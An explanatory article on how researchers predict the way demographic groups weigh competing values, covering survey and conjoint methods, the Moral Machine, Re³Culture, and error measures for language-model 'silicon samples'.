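# Predicting how different groups of people weigh competing values in the same situation

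## What is being predicted

Researchers in psychology, polling and artificial intelligence build models that estimate how the members of a group (an age band, a social class, a religion, a country) would judge a situation in which two values conflict. For example, a man who has got into graduate school asks his sibling to help pay the fees. The sibling can afford it but has two children. The model has to estimate whether members of a given group would think it is all right for the sibling to refuse.

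*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) takes this case from an online advice forum and prints conflicting answers to it. One is that the sibling owes more to their own children and may refuse. Another is that refusing is wrong because family comes first and a chance like this comes once in a lifetime. A third is that refusing is wrong partly for the children's sake, since helping their uncle would set them a good example. The case sets loyalty to a brother against responsibility for one's own children, and it also involves the freedom to spend one's own money as one likes.

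In this literature, a value is a broad standard, such as loyalty, fairness, security or independence, by which a person judges acts and outcomes as good or bad. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose list of ten basic values many survey researchers use, holds that each person ranks values by importance, and that people rarely notice their values until an action would serve one of them and damage another. Choosing whether to take such an action is a value trade-off. The weight of a value is how much it counts in a person's or a group's choices, relative to the other values involved. Someone may therefore prize loyalty very highly and still turn the brother down, because they prize their children's security more.

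A demographic group is a set of people who share some recordable attribute, such as age, income, religion or country, or a combination of these. Using country alone misses many of the differences between groups. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected value questionnaires and judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their distance measure, the value profiles of demographic groups within one culture were 0.306 apart, compared with 0.354 for the profiles of different cultures.

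### The target

The members of a group seldom all agree, so the thing to predict is a set of shares: how many of them would give each possible answer. This is the group answer distribution, and in symbols it is

P(answer | situation, group)

where the bar means "given". For the brother's fees, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Group (invented figures) | Refusing is acceptable | Refusing is wrong |
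|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Over 60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The two groups differ by 25 percentage points on this question, and their majorities take opposite sides. But "older people think it wrong to refuse" would be a poor summary of the lower row, because it leaves out 45% of older people.

Predictions should account for the situation because people's priorities change with the subject. In Yao and colleagues' data, participants emphasized conformity more than self-direction on questions of law and rights, but did the reverse on questions about how to live one's own life. A single ranking of a group's values, used for every case, would not capture this change.

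Pollsters want these predictions because interviewing enough members of a small group is expensive. The results so far should make pollsters cautious. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that artificial respondents estimated the public mood poorly, with especially many errors for Republicans and Black adults. Companies would like to compare product ideas before paying for a consumer panel. Political campaigns hope to use simulated focus groups in a similar way. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes groups whose invented members can differ in age, ethnicity, region and religion.

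Yao and colleagues argue that when AI systems serve many populations, one universal standard ignores real differences and learning every user's values separately takes too many resources, so the community is a workable unit in between. In medicine, when an unconscious patient has left no instructions, the team has to guess what the patient would have chosen, and the views of similar people are one of the few clues available. Errors in such settings could do real damage. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) names policy design and health counselling as high-stakes uses. Ratto found that three leading models, answering for groups in the United States and Canada, did worse than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer.

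### How a language model gives a probability

Most recent attempts use a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers set its internal numbers by having it predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. To write a reply, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

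Suppose a researcher describes the brother's request, names a group, and asks a model to answer "A" if refusing is acceptable and "B" if it is wrong. The model might give "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60 and 0.40. If a company does not release these probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Russo and colleagues did this. They asked a model about each dilemma as many times as they had human judgements of it, then compared how the model's answers and the human judgements were divided.

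Both methods measure only the model's output. The 0.60 is also ambiguous. It could mean that six in ten members of the group would answer "acceptable", or that the model is 60% confident that the typical member would. The second could be true even when the group is unanimous, if the model is unsure which answer they all give. Checking whether 0.60 is a good estimate of the share who would answer "acceptable" requires answers from real members of the group.

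### Five things it is easily confused with

One possible target is an individual's answer. If 55% of people over 60 would condemn the refusal, the best guess about a particular 67-year-old is that she would condemn it too, and that guess will be wrong 45% of the time. Reducing that error requires information about her, because a better estimate for the group would not help. The same limit applies to predictions about the unconscious patient.

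Another target is behaviour, which can differ from what people think is right. People who think it wrong to refuse a brother money may still refuse, and others will give it while thinking they had every right not to. Market research has a similar gap between what people say they will buy and what they buy. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, which used 57 surveys of 9,300 people. Its simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey in matching stated willingness to buy, but the comparison did not include actual purchases.

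The perceived-community view is what a person believes their community expects. Someone may find the refusal acceptable but assume that all their neighbours would be shocked. When Yao and colleagues asked participants for both views separately, the two sets of answers were similar but did not match. If many members privately reject a norm that each thinks the others hold, a survey of perceived expectations will show a consensus that does not exist.

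The model's own recommendation is a fourth candidate, and probably the easiest to mistake for the target, since both are text output by the same model. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, a 2026 paper, shows how much the two can differ. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes are assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of severity (the fraud ranges from $20 of padded travel expenses to $20,000). The researchers asked the model one of three questions: is it right to report this, do people report it, or do you report it? They used 432 prompts for each question and tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, all from 2025 or earlier and well behind the best models of late 2026.

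The models favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average when asked what is right, and in more than 90% of cases when asked what they would do. When asked what people do, they predicted reporting only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was close to the witness. In one example, about a burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right, citing justice and harm to others, but that people do not report such a friend, citing loyalty and betrayal.

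So a user who asks one of these models "is it okay not to pay for my brother?" and takes the reply as what most people think is misreading it, and may be far off. The size of the gap depends on how the model was trained. In one of four variants of OLMo, an openly published model, the shares were 0.84 for "right", 0.11 for "people do" and 0.53 for "I do". In another variant, they were 0.99, 0.78 and 0.99.

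It is unclear how accurate the middle number is. The prompts named no population, so "people" could be anyone. The check against humans was small, with four annotators and 80 cases. According to the paper, the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, so the researchers tested a prediction of what people do against judgements of what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* provides good evidence that a model's answers to the three questions differ, but only weak evidence about real witnesses, and it contains no forecast for any demographic group.

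Last, the target is how people judge the situation, not what is right. James Rachels points out in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (1999) that some societies have believed the earth is flat and others that it is round, yet nobody concludes that the earth has no shape. What people believe does not by itself establish what is true. Some philosophers hold that moral truth depends on a group's standards. But even they need a further argument, because according to the revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers generally agree that moral disagreement alone would not establish their view. Knowing that 70% of a group would excuse the sibling therefore does not settle whether the sibling deserves to be excused.

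### Verdicts, weights and beliefs

Even a perfect forecast of the share of people who give each answer leaves out their reasons. Yao and colleagues describe a participant from Singapore and one from China who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant prioritized accurate and verifiable information, while the Chinese participant prioritized a safe and orderly society. These two individuals' views may not be typical of their countries. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a similar difference in reasons between people and language models. Anthropic's Claude matched the human majority's verdict in 94% of cases about duty, yet the overlap between the principles that people and models selected for such cases was only 0.235, on a scale where 1 means identical selections.

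A toy calculation, again with invented figures, shows why this matters for prediction. Suppose a typical member of a group multiplies the weight of loyalty by what the brother stands to gain, and the weight of the children's security by what the children stand to lose. This person condemns the refusal if the first product is larger.

| Group and case | Weights (loyalty, children) | Stakes (brother, children) | Totals | Refusing is |
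|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners, small loss to children | 0.4, 0.6 | 8, 4 | 3.2 against 2.4 | wrong |
| Southerners, small loss to children | 0.7, 0.3 | 8, 4 | 5.6 against 1.2 | wrong |
| Northerners, large loss to children | 0.4, 0.6 | 8, 7 | 3.2 against 4.2 | acceptable |
| Southerners, large loss to children | 0.7, 0.3 | 8, 7 | 5.6 against 2.1 | wrong |

When the children have little to lose, the two groups give similar verdicts, and a model that had learned only those verdicts would treat the groups as interchangeable. When the sacrifice is larger, their verdicts differ. Predicting the groups' verdicts in an unfamiliar case therefore requires some knowledge of how much weight each group gives to the competing values.

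By the same arithmetic, groups with the same values can disagree because they expect different consequences. Suppose two groups both have the Northerners' weights and face the same request. One expects the state to pay for the children's education and puts the children's loss at 4, while the other expects to pay for it and puts the loss at 7, so they reach opposite verdicts. Rachels gives the well-known example of a society that refuses to eat cows even when food is short because its members believe that human souls pass into animals after death. They agree with everyone else that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but they believe a cow might be her.

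How much real disagreement can be explained this way is disputed. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports the relativist's reply that differences of belief or circumstance account for some moral disagreements but not for many others, such as those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. In the case of the brother's fees, two groups could differ in their values or only in their beliefs or circumstances, and a forecaster can't tell which from their answer shares alone. Asking the members how much they think the children would lose would help to distinguish the two.

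## How value trade-offs are measured in people

Researchers have three main ways to measure how people weigh a brother's need against his nieces' and nephews' security. They can ask how important family loyalty and security are to people in general. They can write many versions of the request, randomly varying how much the brother would gain and how much the children would lose, and record which requests people think are acceptable to refuse. Or they can present a single request and ask people to rank the values relevant to it. A model can learn different things from each kind of data.

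### Rating values one at a time

General questionnaires are cheap and widely used. In the PVQ-21, a standard test of Schwartz's ten values, respondents read 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be loyal to friends, and mark how much each one resembles them. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which grew out of work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, respondents rate how much harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter when they judge right and wrong. Respondents to the World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since 1981, rate practices such as divorce and cheating on taxes on a scale from never to always justifiable.

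Ratings like these work well for comparing large populations over time. A question about a single practice also directly measures how a group's answers are distributed, such as the share of people over 60 who think divorce is never justifiable. But respondents never have to give up one value for another. They can give both loyalty and security the top rating, and many people rate nearly everything as important. Researchers often subtract each person's average rating to get a relative order, but that still doesn't show how much security the person would give up for a given amount of loyalty. In the earlier example of the Northerners and Southerners, the verdict depended on both the weights and the stakes, and a general questionnaire doesn't specify any stakes.

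Yao and colleagues tested how well such a questionnaire predicts which values people prioritize in particular situations. Participants filled in PVQ-21 and later ranked the values that guided their answers to specific questions. A language model mapped the values they had picked onto Schwartz's ten, and the researchers compared these in pairs. The value a participant had scored higher on the questionnaire was also the one they ranked higher in the situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from participants with very different profiles predicted the rankings less well, so the questionnaire answers do contain some information about the person.

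The true figure may be somewhat higher, because each value the language model misclassified would pull the score towards 50%. The test also concerned individuals, and a group's average profile might predict better, since individual quirks partly cancel out. Even so, with a score of 53%, someone's general values are a poor basis for predicting their verdict on the brother's fees.

One reason for the low score is the reversal between conformity and self-direction described earlier. On law and rights, participants emphasized conformity more than self-direction (an average of 0.201 versus 0.153), but on choices about one's own life they emphasized self-direction more (0.361 versus 0.115). A questionnaire profile puts the two values in one fixed order, so it will get the order wrong for one of these subjects.

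### Choices with randomly varied features

In a conjoint experiment, a method long used in market research, people choose between options that differ in several features at once. The researchers assign the features at random, so options with a given feature are otherwise the same, on average, as options without it. If people choose the options with that feature more often, the feature must be the reason. The researchers infer from these choices how much weight people give each feature, so respondents don't have to state it.

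The Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), is by far the largest experiment of this kind on moral questions. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The site opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

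A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. In all of them the site also varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This design allowed about 26 million different dilemmas. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the age dilemmas always had the same number of characters on each side and matched them by sex, so a girl might be set against an elderly woman.

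For each feature, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its features changes and the rest vary at random. For age it is

AMCE(young) = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

where both probabilities are averages over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49. In the analysed age dilemmas, a younger group always faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must therefore be about 0.745 and 0.255, which means that respondents spared the younger side roughly three times out of four.

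Respondents also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally, and had weaker preferences for sparing people of higher status, fit people and women. They had only slight preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course (an AMCE of 0.06).

Awad and colleagues then calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and used a clustering method to group countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

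- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France, and some countries and territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. The clusters hardly differed in how strongly they favoured pedestrians or people who obeyed the law.

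Some of the differences between countries fit other facts about them. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed the road illegally, perhaps because they were used to seeing people break such rules. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that the data are reliable even though respondents were self-selected.

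Individual demographics mattered much less. Nearly 493,000 users filled in an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, presumably on the same scale as the AMCEs. Gender and religiosity had the most notable effects. When the researchers compared contrasting groups, such as users earning under $10,000 a year and those earning over $80,000, every group leaned the same way on every feature. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

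Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't need this information about individuals. Forecasters may still need it, because they are trying to predict how groups differ, and two groups can differ by several percentage points even when their majorities agree. The sample may also make groups look more alike than they are, because it consisted mostly of internet users interested in technology. A devout 70-year-old who plays a viral game about self-driving cars may not be typical of devout 70-year-olds. Religion and class also have less bearing on crash dilemmas about strangers than on questions about divorce or caring for a parent.

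### Why an AMCE does not reveal the majority

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. A positive AMCE therefore does not necessarily mean that most people prefer the attribute.

Suppose five people choose which of two groups to save. Separate coin tosses decide whether each group is young or old and whether it is large or small. (In the real Moral Machine, the age dilemmas never set two young groups against each other, and the groups were equal in size.) Two of the five people save the young, and consider size only if both groups are the same age. The other three save the larger group, or the old if the groups are the same size.

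A person who puts age first always saves a young group over an old one. A young group faces an old group half the time and another young group the other half, and in those matchups between young groups it is saved half the time on average. Its overall chance of being saved is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while an old group's chance is 0.25.

For someone who puts size first, a young group has a 0.375 chance of winning and an old group has a 0.625 chance. The young group differs in size from its rival half the time and wins half of those contests, which contributes 0.25. When the sizes are equal, it loses to an old group and has an even chance against an identical young one, which adds 0.125.

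| People (invented example) | Chance of saving a young group | Chance of saving an old group | AMCE for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who put age first | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Three who put size first | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| Average of all five | 0.525 | 0.475 | +0.05 |

The AMCE favours the young, although three of the five people would save the old if everything else were equal. The two who prefer the young care more about age, so age affects more of their choices and they have more influence on the average.

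Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces an example from Abramson and colleagues with five voters and candidates who differ in gender and party. Most voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but the AMCE for being a man is −1/15 because the two voters who prefer women care more about gender. Other political scientists defend the AMCE, arguing that it measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is often what election researchers want to know. Imai points out that the two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree only about whether the number is useful.

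An average marginal component effect (AMCE) isn't enough to predict how a group would judge a particular case, because it averages over many situations. It also depends on which situations the researchers included. Awad and colleagues expected that the AMCEs for age and four other features would have been half as large if similar groups (young against young, say) had faced each other as often as contrasting ones, even with no change in anyone's moral views. Comparing AMCEs from differently designed experiments is therefore risky, even if all the experiments concern age.

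A very large AMCE implies that a sizable share of respondents lean the same way. If respondents spared the younger side 74.5% of the time on average, and each respondent counts equally, then at least about 49% of them must have spared it more than half the time. The share would be this low only if these people always spared the young and everyone else did so exactly half the time. This is unlikely, so the true share is probably a good deal higher. For staying on course, which has an AMCE of 0.06, the same calculation gives a minimum of 6%.

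Country scores can be misread in a similar way. The Moral Machine's public website rescales each AMCE across 117 countries, giving 0 to the country with the lowest value and 1 to the country with the highest:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use these scores to test language models. The United States scores 0.68 on sparing more lives, and Japan scores 0.00. Ng and Kasneci explain that every ranked country prefers to save more people, so Japan's score means that its preference is the weakest, not that Japanese respondents don't care how many people die.

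If the lowest AMCE were 0.40 and the highest 0.60 (invented figures), Japan's score of 0.00 would correspond to an AMCE of 0.40, and its respondents would save the larger group 70% of the time. American respondents would do so about 77% of the time. A score of 0.50 marks the midpoint between the two extreme countries, not indifference. That midpoint need not be the median country's score, although Ng and Kasneci describe it that way.

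### When respondents may refuse to discriminate

In the Moral Machine experiment, participants could not answer that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people appear to prefer unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

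When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was offered as a third option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Respondents might have liked the third option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, rather than one that also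 considered features such as age and gender.

Bigman and Gray argue that the Moral Machine might have revealed a racial bias if it had forced people to choose between Black and white victims. That result would hardly show that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues accept that the method affects the result, but argue that the wording of the new questions favoured equality. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Even the more neutral wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also point out that a visitor who wanted to ignore age could have decided every dilemma on other grounds. If millions had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

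After a session of dilemmas, users could also set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The settings of 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common setting was equal treatment. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

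The two sides agree that when people can ask for equal treatment, they mostly do so for gender, fitness and status. Age is still in dispute, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents in the first study wanted equal treatment, while users' slider settings clearly favoured the young. Both results are hard to trust fully. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, which may have kept people from moving it all the way to the middle. Awad and colleagues got a similar result when they counted only users who had moved that slider, but those users could also have stopped short of the middle.

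"Equal treatment" is ambiguous, as Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that proposes asking about impartiality instead. A car could ignore age by never swerving, by picking victims at random or by always saving the larger group, but it would kill different people under each rule.

A model trained on people's forced choices can learn a preference that those same people reject when they have another option. A forecast should therefore specify which answers were available.

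### Ranking values in one situation

The third method is to ask people directly which values guided them in a particular case. Yao and colleagues did this on a large scale to build the Re³Culture dataset. They recruited more than 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and checked that each person had a long-standing connection to the culture. They sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, but did not try to match each country's population exactly.

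The situations came from real conversations with chatbots and from earlier research datasets. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, discarded questions that facts alone could settle or that seemed unrealistic. Further automated checks kept questions on which different value priorities could lead to different answers. Participants then chose from the remaining questions and answered only those they rated at least 4 for importance in their culture, for how differently other cultures would see them, and for realism.

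For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing and ranked them. They then wrote an answer based on that ranking and noted which responses would be inappropriate. The dataset covers more than 6,000 situated questions and includes over 20,000 general principles, such as that people in Singapore are encouraged to look after their parents' well-being.

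The rankings show reasons that a verdict alone leaves out. For example, the Singaporean and Chinese participants who wanted to hold media companies responsible had different reasons. To check that the rankings were related to the answers, Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer fitted its ranking. The model judged that 95.3% of the answers did. When the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking and kept the answers the same, the figure fell to 84.5%. The order of the top two values therefore carries some information, but most answers fitted either order.

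Large datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies are a poor substitute for asking people about their values. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for their preferences in PRISM, an earlier dataset, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Just 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The proportion that mentioned values did not rise steadily as the two replies' values grew further apart.

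A situated ranking shows which value someone puts first, but not how large a loss would change the order. If someone ranks loyalty above the children's security, a conjoint experiment could find that point by varying the loss to the children. People may also decide by instinct and then choose values to justify the decision. Re³Culture probably exaggerates how much cultures disagree about everyday dilemmas, because participants only answered questions on which they expected cultures to differ. It also has thousands of questions but only about 700 participants, too few to give a reliable answer distribution for most individual questions.

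Within those limits, the data show that a national average is a weak guide to the groups inside a country. In Re³Culture, demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much on the Schwartz questionnaire as whole cultures did. The Moral Machine found small demographic effects, but it measured choices about crashes, while Re³Culture measured general values. Chance also plays a larger part in Re³Culture, because a subgroup of a 150-person sample may have only a few dozen members, and small samples differ even when the underlying groups do not. But chance can't easily explain the whole result, since random subsets of a community resembled the full sample more closely than demographic subgroups did.

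The situated rankings were most alike when two people shared both a culture and a topic, and differed more when either one changed. Some of the topic effect may come from the method, because each question had its own list of values.

Participants completed these tasks twice, once giving their own view and once giving what they thought their community's view was. The two sets of answers differed somewhat. Yao and colleagues suggest that the community answers may overstate highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people privately think. If a survey doesn't specify which view to give, its answers may be a mixture of both.

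Yao and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the participants. They tried models with no instructions about culture, models told to answer as a member of a culture or demographic group, and models further trained on cultural data. Telling a model whom to represent helped, but the simulated answers still matched the full human sample less closely than answers from random subsets of participants did. The simulated answers also varied too little between demographic groups.

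The simulations matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, they came closer to what people thought their community's views were than to people's personal views. Checking the simulations only against those perceived community views would therefore have overstated how accurately they captured people's own values. Newer models may do better.

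## What counts as an accurate prediction, and how accurate one could be

Researchers compare a model's predictions with real survey answers in several ways, which often give conflicting results. A model can closely predict the share of each group that chooses each answer and still be badly wrong about how the groups differ.

### Measures of error

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error. For each group and question, a researcher takes the difference between the predicted and the actual share, ignores its sign, and averages the results:

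mean absolute error = average of |predicted share − actual share|

If a model predicts that 60% of people over 60 would excuse the sibling who refuses to pay, and 45% do, the error is 15 percentage points.

This works well for yes-or-no questions, but many surveys offer more than two answers, often in a natural order. Suppose people can say that refusing is acceptable, that it depends, or that it is wrong, and that two models each assign 20% of the group to an incorrect answer.

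| Invented figures | Acceptable | Depends | Wrong | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | | |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 13 points | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 13 points | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Model A moves these people from "acceptable" to "depends". Model B moves them all the way to "wrong", which is a worse mistake, but the mean absolute error is the same. The Wasserstein distance (or earth-mover's distance) does pick up the difference, because it counts how many steps along the scale the misplaced answers would have to travel. For ordered answers, it is the sum of the differences between running totals:

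Wasserstein distance = sum over answers of |predicted share up to that answer − actual share up to that answer|

Model B's running totals are 0.30, 0.50 and 1.00, against real totals of 0.50, 0.70 and 1.00, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 steps. With only two possible answers, this distance equals the absolute error in the predicted share for either answer.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers, so it also suits questions whose answers have none, such as which party someone supports. If p is the actual share of an answer, q the predicted share and m the average of the two, then

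Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)

and the distance is its square root. Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, Model B gets a slightly better score than Model A, because the formula depends on ratios and Model A doubles the share of a small category. Readers also need to check which version a paper uses. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report the divergence, while Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, report the distance. A divergence of 0.04 and a distance of 0.20 are the same result.

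Correlation across questions measures how consistently a model's predicted shares rise and fall with the real shares, but not how close the predictions are to them. If 20%, 40% and 60% of a group say yes to three questions and a model predicts 50%, 55% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the mean absolute error is 15 percentage points. High correlations are also easy to get when the questions cover acts as different as divorce and cheating on taxes, since almost anyone could guess which of these more people condemn.

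### Three predictors with the same error

None of these measures directly shows whether a model knows how groups differ. Suppose two groups of equal size answer the same question, and 70% of Group A and 50% of Group B say yes. The group gap is 20 points, and a prediction's error in the gap is

error in the gap = (predicted A − predicted B) − (actual A − actual B)

Here are three predictions:

| Prediction for A and B | Errors | Mean absolute error | Predicted gap | Error in the gap |
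|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 10 and 10 | 10 points | 0 | −20 |
| 80% and 60% | 10 and 10 | 10 points | 20 | 0 |
| 85% and 45% | 15 and 5 | 10 points | 40 | +20 |

All three have the same mean absolute error. But the 60/60 prediction contains no difference between the groups, 80/60 gets the difference exactly right, and 85/45 doubles it. Squaring the errors helps to separate these mistakes, because for two equal groups

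mean squared error = (error in the overall average)² + (half the error in the gap)²

The 60/60 prediction gets the overall average right, so all of its squared error of 100 comes from misjudging the gap between the groups. The 80/60 prediction also has a squared error of 100, but all of it comes from overestimating yes answers overall. For the 85/45 prediction, 25 comes from overestimating yes answers overall and 100 from misjudging the gap.

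Exaggeration like that in the 85/45 prediction is common. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, answer as individual survey respondents, the median gap between its simulated groups was more than twice the real one. They also measured exaggeration with eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. If eta-squared is higher for the simulated people than for the real ones, the model has made people too predictable from their demographics.

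The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who needs to know how many people over 60 would excuse the sibling should look at the mean absolute error, or at the Wasserstein distance if the answers form a scale. Jensen-Shannon distance is better for unordered answers. Someone deciding which of many questions to put in a survey may only need the correlation. Anyone who wants to know whether old and young disagree, and by how much, needs the error in the predicted gap between them, because a good score on the other measures doesn't guarantee that the gap is right.

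The 60/60 prediction is also the overall-average baseline, the simple rule that gives every group the whole sample's average answer. With two equal groups, its mean absolute error is always half the gap. It is off by 10 points when the groups are 20 points apart, but by only 2 when they are 4 points apart. A model with an error of 5 points would therefore be a real improvement in one case and worse than having no model of the groups in the other. A study that reports the 5 points without the baseline leaves its readers unable to tell which. (This is the rule that, in Ratto's tests, three leading models failed to beat.)

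Predictions about individuals need baselines too, because without them a model's accuracy might be mistaken for insight into people. Chen and colleagues used four: the most common answer to each question, the most common answer among people with the same demographics (a demographic lookup), and two statistical models trained on demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the demographic lookup predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly and the better statistical model 62.2%. The best of four language models only tied with the lookup.

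All such baselines require human answers to the same question. Nobody has the overall average for a new question, so the fair comparison for a model is what a pollster could learn from a small, cheap pilot survey.

### Matching whole respondents

The measures so far apply to one question at a time. Companies and researchers often also want the simulated people in a silicon sample to resemble real ones. A silicon sample is a set of artificial survey respondents created by having a language model answer as people with stated attributes.

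Suppose half of a group thinks both that the sibling may refuse and that grown children may leave an ageing parent's care to the state, and the other half rejects both views. If simulated people answered each question by a separate coin toss, the share accepting each view would be correct. But half of the simulated people would accept one view and reject the other, which no real member of the group does.

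Kumagae and Kaneko propose a measure of this problem, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's complete set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, from 0 (identical on every question) to 1. For every real respondent they find the nearest simulated one, and then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance within which 95% of the real people have a simulated counterpart. They divide this by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

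respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distance to nearest simulated person / 95th percentile of distance to nearest other real person

A value of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be. A higher value means some real people have nobody like them in the simulation.

The test used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 people), which covers voting and party loyalty. Kumagae and Kaneko defined hundreds of groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight attributes each, and generated 100 simulated people for every group. The six models they used, all small or older by the standards of late 2026, were GPT-5.4 nano, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B.

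| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

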